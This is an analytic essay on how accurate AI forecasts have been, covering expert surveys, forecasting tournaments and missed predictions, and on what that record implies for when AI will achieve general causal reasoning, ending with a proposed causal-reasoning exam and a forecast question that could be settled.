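The respondents had been getting less optimistic about this, too. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in October 2023 they thought a solution to such a problem was 27 years away, in 2050. By the end of 2024 their date was about four years later, although they had moved their date for HLMI forward to 2042. If both 2024 dates were right, machines would do every task better than people for about twelve years before solving a famous problem. That is possible, because people have not solved such problems either, but it is more likely that few respondents compared the two answers.

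Other groups' forecasts were more accurate, but still not good. Tetlock and Karger (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues add that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at 30%. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 in response to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it may stay open for some time after an AI solves a problem.

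These forecasts also show how much a score depends on the deadline. If the September result counts, the panel's 60% by 2040 gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is good. Todd's 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 gets 0.86, which is terrible. Yet one person could consistently hold both views, since the probability could rise from 7% in 2027 to 60% in 2040. With its 2040 deadline, the panel's question did not penalise anyone for expecting the solution a decade late.

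Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who predicted this. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's forecast of July 2025 as "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. That was reasonable, and many mathematicians would have agreed.

Armstrong and Sotala had described the difficulty in 2012, when they distinguished progress by "grind", meaning large amounts of fairly ordinary work, from progress by insight. Project managers can estimate grind quite well, but insight is much harder to date. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. They recommended far wider margins of error for forecasts that depend on insight, and the results of 2026 support this advice. Wider margins mean that a breakthrough may come much earlier than forecast as well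 as much later, although people usually take such advice only as a warning that it may never come.

Surprise was widespread among specialists. In *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Smith (2026) summarises a report in which an international committee of experts lists mathematics among the fields that people had believed were beyond AI's reach.

### Radiologists and other missed deadlines

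Some well-known forecasts were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and marked four of them as misses. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth prediction, that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, was correct.

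One success in five looks much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, partly because the predictions are graded differently. The ledger counts a prediction as missed if the deadline passes, whether the event comes three months later or never, while Todd considers how late it was. The ledger's five cases also can't show how often AI leaders are right, because the ledger consists of the predictions that got the most attention, and people tend to repeat a prediction because it is extreme.

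Hinton's case is different because his deadline passed five years ago and hospitals still employ radiologists. He predicted the end of an occupation, so he could have been roughly right about how well AI can read scans and still wrong about the job. Radiologists also decide which scans to take, carry out procedures and answer for mistakes, and a hospital needs permission and money to replace them.

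### Errors by forecaster, target and distance

Superforecasters have the weakest record on AI, even though they matched the experts on the tournament's questions overall. They gave the four AI results an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%, probably because superforecasters rely on how often things have changed in the past. That works well for most subjects but badly for one that is speeding up. They seem to be adjusting. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

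All three groups still underestimated near-term progress. They expected the length of such tasks to reach between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

Enthusiasts did better than the panel on at least one benchmark. The AI Digest's readers expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while most of the panel had more recent evidence but expected less than Todd's 32% even a year later. But believing AGI is near does not by itself make people more accurate. Among the AI Digest's readers, those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The Persuasion Tournament likewise found no link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs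 about long-term risk.

Forecast errors depend at least as much on the kind of target as on the kind of forecaster. People have usually underestimated benchmark scores. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier contest with cash prizes did so too, but overestimated other signs of progress, such as computing power, counts of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Metaculus forecasts about AI are still useful. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions in which Metaculus forecasts beat a simple formula both on AI and on other subjects, though the margin on AI was about 30% smaller than average.

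Discoveries are harder to forecast than benchmark scores because there is usually no score to extrapolate. AI either has or has not solved a given problem, and forecasters can't tell from earlier failures whether success is two years away or fifty.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society have erred in both directions. Forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and, slightly, how much people would use it at work. They overestimated how much Americans would worry about it, and Hinton overestimated how soon it would replace people. The AI Digest's readers gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from biological, chemical and nuclear misuse to "high" during 2025, and it did. They had doubted that a model could give much practical help to someone without expert training. Customer spending can rise quickly because each customer decides separately,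 whereas replacing an occupation takes agreement from employers, regulators and often the public.

Errors have also been larger for forecasts that looked further ahead. Most of the one-year benchmark forecasts were within about 12 points, while in the three-year forecasts from 2022, superforecasters, at least, gave less than a 10% chance to what happened. For forecasts of several decades, the record is skewed towards those that were too late. If an event predicted in 2024 for 2054 has already happened, as in mathematics, we know the forecast was too late, but we can't know that such a forecast was too early until 2054. The same survey covered dozens of other tasks, and we won't know for many years which of its long forecasts were right or too optimistic.

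## How far that record bears on causal reasoning

In late 2024, AI researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a famous problem in mathematics, but it took about two. Someone who expects general causal reasoning in 2045 might wonder whether to shorten that wait as sharply. That depends on how similar causal reasoning is to the abilities that forecasters misjudged, and on what that person means by the term.

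### One trend behind many scores

The main reason to move the date is that AI systems tend to get better at many things together. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Ninety-six versions of AI models had scores on all twelve tests, which cover academic knowledge, scientific coding and paid professional work, among other things. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. Zhu also predicted scores on each of the four tests of paid work from a simple average of the other eleven, which accounted for 77% of the variation.

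Other analyses also find that a single factor explains most of the variation in models' test scores. It explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% among 19 models on five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). If causal reasoning follows the same trend, people who underestimated the trend have probably underestimated causal reasoning too.

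However, none of Zhu's twelve tests measures causal reasoning, and the scores may rise together for a reason that does not extend to it. Newer models have had more computing power and better data, and developers train them for the abilities that popular tests measure. Mathematics and coding scores could therefore rise together without either ability improving the other, while an ability that developers neglected might lag. Release date alone accounts for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu tried to remove the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 75% to 60%, but the sample was too small to establish that the share had really fallen.

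There are also exceptions to the trend. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions, although that figure may be based on as few as five models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts most scores well, but that some models specialise. For example, many Claude models have been strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

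Even a perfect correlation between mathematics and causal test scores would not show when AI will reach general causal reasoning. Suppose each new model gains five percentage points on both tests, but the mathematics score starts at 70% and the causal score at 20%. The scores are perfectly correlated, yet the mathematics score reaches 90% after four new models and the causal score after fourteen.

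Progress towards a threshold can also look sudden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. Long causal investigations could do the same. If an investigation has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 35% of investigations, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 90%. The common trend is therefore a good reason to expect improvement, but only weak evidence that systems will succeed by a particular year.

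### Checking a proof and checking a cause

Mathematics and programming have the advantage that a computer can check an answer at once. Epoch AI points out that the FrontierMath problems have automatically verifiable answers. It describes even the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench as very "clean", with good feedback and little happening in parallel, unlike real AI research. If a check takes one minute, a single computer can check more than 500,000 answers in a year. A five-year drug trial gives one result, which extra money can't speed up, and a counterfactual about a single patient can never be checked.

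This is a serious objection to applying the mathematics result to causal reasoning, but it holds for only part of the subject. Once somebody has stated the assumptions, working out whether a causal question is identifiable is a mathematical problem, and a program can often check the answer. For this kind of work, the unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics is good evidence that progress may also be faster than people expect.

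Learning to experiment is an intermediate case. A system can get quick feedback in simulated worlds, but the skill it learns there may not carry over to the real world. Developers could also ask a system to predict the results of real trials that finished after its training data ends. They could then check its predictions against real results without running new experiments, but only for treatments that somebody had already thought worth testing.

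The record in mathematics is least useful for predicting when AI will choose the right assumptions in a new field, for example by suspecting that mosquitoes spread malaria when everybody blames bad air. Confirming such a suspicion takes field work, equipment and often permission. Forecasts that depended on institutions as well as on AI have sometimes been too early rather than too late, as with the replacement of radiologists.

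### A correction that gives an impossible date

The simplest way to use the mathematics result is as a ratio. The wait was 2 years instead of the forecast 30, or about 0.07 of the forecast. When AI Impacts ran its survey in October 2023, the respondents' date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, according to Grace and colleagues, which was 24 years away. Multiplying 24 by 0.07 gives 1.7 years, so by this ratio HLMI should have arrived in mid-2025.

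It did not, and the same correction fails for other forecasts. The December 2024 survey put HLMI 18 years away, and the correction moves that date to March 2026. For the 2023 forecast of 12 years for discovering the laws of a virtual world, the correction gives August 2024, but GPT-5.2, released after that date, still proposed wrong causal links in simulated systems of six variables.

The ratio is misleading because it can be calculated only for milestones that AI has already reached. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 milestones a median forecast of 30 years, and they are exactly right. Each milestone has the same small chance of arriving every year, and half will arrive within 30 years. Four or five will then arrive in the first two years by luck. If only those are counted, every one will have come at least 15 times sooner than its median forecast, even though the forecasters made no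 mistake.

A fairer calculation includes the milestones that have not arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers forecast 30 years for each of ten similar milestones, and that AI reaches one of them after two years. Ten milestones over two years make 20 milestone-years, with one arrival. If the chance of arrival is constant, that suggests an average wait of 20 years for each milestone and a median of about 13.9. The ratio becomes 13.9/30, or 0.46, which moves HLMI from 2047 to late 2034. But one arrival is very little evidence, and a standard 95% interval for the median wait runs from about two and a half years to more than 500.

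HLMI also differs from a mathematics problem as a forecasting target, because it does not arrive until machines can do the last and hardest task. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. The same applies to general causal reasoning, since a system that answers every written question but can't design an experiment has not achieved it, however early it could answer the questions.

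Forecasts with a fixed deadline avoid the selection problem because they can be scored whether or not AI succeeds. Such forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. That is a reason to expect higher scores on causal tests in the next year or two than forecasters predict, but it doesn't justify dividing a 20-year forecast by 15.

### How the definition changes the date

A forecaster can also change the date considerably by defining "causal reasoning" differently, without changing any opinion about AI. The table shows one imaginary forecaster's views under three definitions. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any survey.

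| Chance that AI can do this by the end of the year | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer causal questions put in words, and decline those that have no answer | 50% | 80% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 2027 |
| Also find causes in simulated worlds by choosing experiments | 15% | 40% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 2032 |
| Also do all this in unfamiliar real domains, and think of causes that nobody listed | 3% | 12% | 28% | 40% | 60% | 2045 |

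Suppose someone asks this forecaster when AI will master causal reasoning, without saying which reading they mean. The forecaster can weight each reading by the probability that the questioner means it, then average the chances for each year. With weights of 60% for written questions, 30% for simulated experiments and 10% for real domains, the chance by the end of 2030 is 0.6 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 61%.

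| Weight on written questions | Weight on simulated experiments | Weight on real domains | Chance by the end of 2030 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 61% | 2029 |
| One third | One third | One third | 44% | 2032 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 27% | 2037 |

The median moves by eight years across the rows, although the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same. Two people who each had only one reading in mind could differ by up to 18 years. The table would need another row for a reading as strict as Hassabis's 1911 test.

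The weights represent doubt about what the question means. Each reading includes the ones above it, so for someone who wants to know when AI will do all of these things, the weights don't apply and the answer is 2045.

Adamczewski faced a version of this problem in his reanalysis for AI Impacts. More of the 2023 respondents had answered the question about tasks than the one about occupations, so pooling all the answers would have favoured the earlier date. He gave the two questions equal weight instead, which was a choice about definitions that another analyst could reasonably have made differently. He also mentions a more radical interpretation, that opinions which change so much with the wording are undefined or unstable, and that it is therefore wrong to say the experts disagree.

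### A forecast question that could be settled

A better question would specify exactly what a system has to do. An example is "Will an AI system on public sale by 31 December 2028 pass a new causal reasoning exam, described below?" The numbers that follow are suggestions, but a usable question needs a specific number in each case.

The exam would have 900 written problems from a dozen fields, with 300 on each of the three rungs. A program would generate a new structural causal model, story and dataset for each problem. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping such programs private so that models cannot learn their patterns. One third of the problems would be unidentifiable. To pass, a system would need 90% on the identifiable problems and 90% on the unidentifiable ones on each rung. With a single overall mark, a system that answered every identifiable problem correctly but never abstained could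 score 67%.

The organisers would also check that the system uses the causal information. They would delete the facts needed to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, replace familiar names with invented ones, and tell the system to guess. Its score should fall to within five percentage points of 50%. A system guessing at random would land outside that range about one time in 600, compared with about one time in six if there were only 200 questions. Following another suggestion by Clarke and colleagues, the organisers would train a simple classifier on a sample of the intact problems. If it did much better than chance, the problems would contain shortcuts and the organisers would have to rewrite them.

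In the practical part, the system would investigate 50 simulated worlds that do not follow textbook laws. It would receive an incomplete list of variables and a limited number of experiments, and some worlds would contain a hidden common cause. After choosing its experiments, it would have to predict the effects of new interventions and say which counterfactual questions remained open.

Thirty professionals who analyse causes, such as epidemiologists and economists, would take the same exam with the same software, instructions and time. The system would have to do at least as well as the median professional in the practical part. Sarma and colleagues warn that the human scores in AI tests often lack the rigour and transparency that a fair comparison needs, so the organisers would publish how they chose and paid the professionals. Their answers would also help expose errors in the answer key.

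Three judges, named in advance and without funding from AI developers, would decide whether a system had passed. Sarma and colleagues describe why independence matters. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not learn this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned model in a public ranking that was substantially different from the version it released. The judges would therefore test only the version on sale. If nobody ran the exam, the forecast question would be void, because the lack of an exam is not evidence that AI would have failed.

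The criteria should not add unrelated delays, such as the wait for journal publication in the Metaculus question about Millennium Prize problems. The relevant date for the causal exam would be the day the system took it.

A pass would count against the view that a breakthrough is still missing if the system learned its causal methods in training. If its developers attached a separate causal inference engine, a pass would fit Pearl's proposal to combine language models with the existing mathematics of causation. The judges should therefore ask developers to disclose any such engine.

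If systems passed the written part but kept failing the practical part after several more years of training, that would be evidence against the view that causal reasoning emerges without a new method. If scores stayed high after the organisers deleted the causal information, that would support the causal-parrot hypothesis and weaken the case for treating ordinary test scores as evidence of causal reasoning. Confident answers to unidentifiable problems would show that a system was unreliable, but not which view is right, since the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't prevent a system from learning to abstain.

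A single result would shift opinion only moderately. Suppose people who expect causal reasoning to emerge give a 70% chance of a pass by the deadline, and people who think it still needs a breakthrough give 20%. An observer who started out equally confident in the two views would be 78% confident in the first after a pass and 27% confident in it after a failure.

Passing the exam would still be easier than reaching general causal reasoning. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms need concrete criteria, which usually describe something narrower than AGI, and that this probably makes their dates too early. Likewise, an AI that passed this exam would meet the second reading in the table of definitions, which has a median forecast of 2032, but not the third.

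### What the 2026 review of forecasting methods recommends

Sarma and colleagues identify the same gap between the questions forecasters can be scored on and the ones people care about. Nobody can have a track record on AGI, because it happens only once, and accuracy on questions about next year may not carry over to questions about the distant future. There is also no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

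Their main remedy is a series of forecasting contests on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard wording and resolution criteria. Organisers could then see which forecasters do well and give their long-term forecasts more weight, although nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. The review cites an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers became better calibrated by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress, so it isn't safe to assume that any group will correct itself.

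In their review, Sarma and colleagues say the central disagreement in the field is probably whether larger versions of current systems can reach AGI. They expect the most informative evidence to come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. They would look for robust performance on causal inference, unfamiliar reasoning problems and long tasks with many steps, among other things. If performance on these stayed poor despite a huge increase in computing power, that would strengthen the case that current systems lack a necessary method. They add that nobody has worked out how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated recombination of familiar examples.

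These recommendations summarise existing research and add no new data. Language models wrote most of the review's text under the direction of researchers, who checked the facts and citations. The proposal for short-term questions is still sensible, because it would begin to produce evidence within two years.

A prominent causal exam might also lead companies to work on causal reasoning sooner, and so bring forward the date when AI reaches general causal reasoning. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasts influence funding and effort, and that developers train for well-known tests. They also concede that most of their proposals will come too late to matter if AGI is only months or a few years away. An exam that somebody started designing in 2027 and first ran in 2028 would face the same risk.
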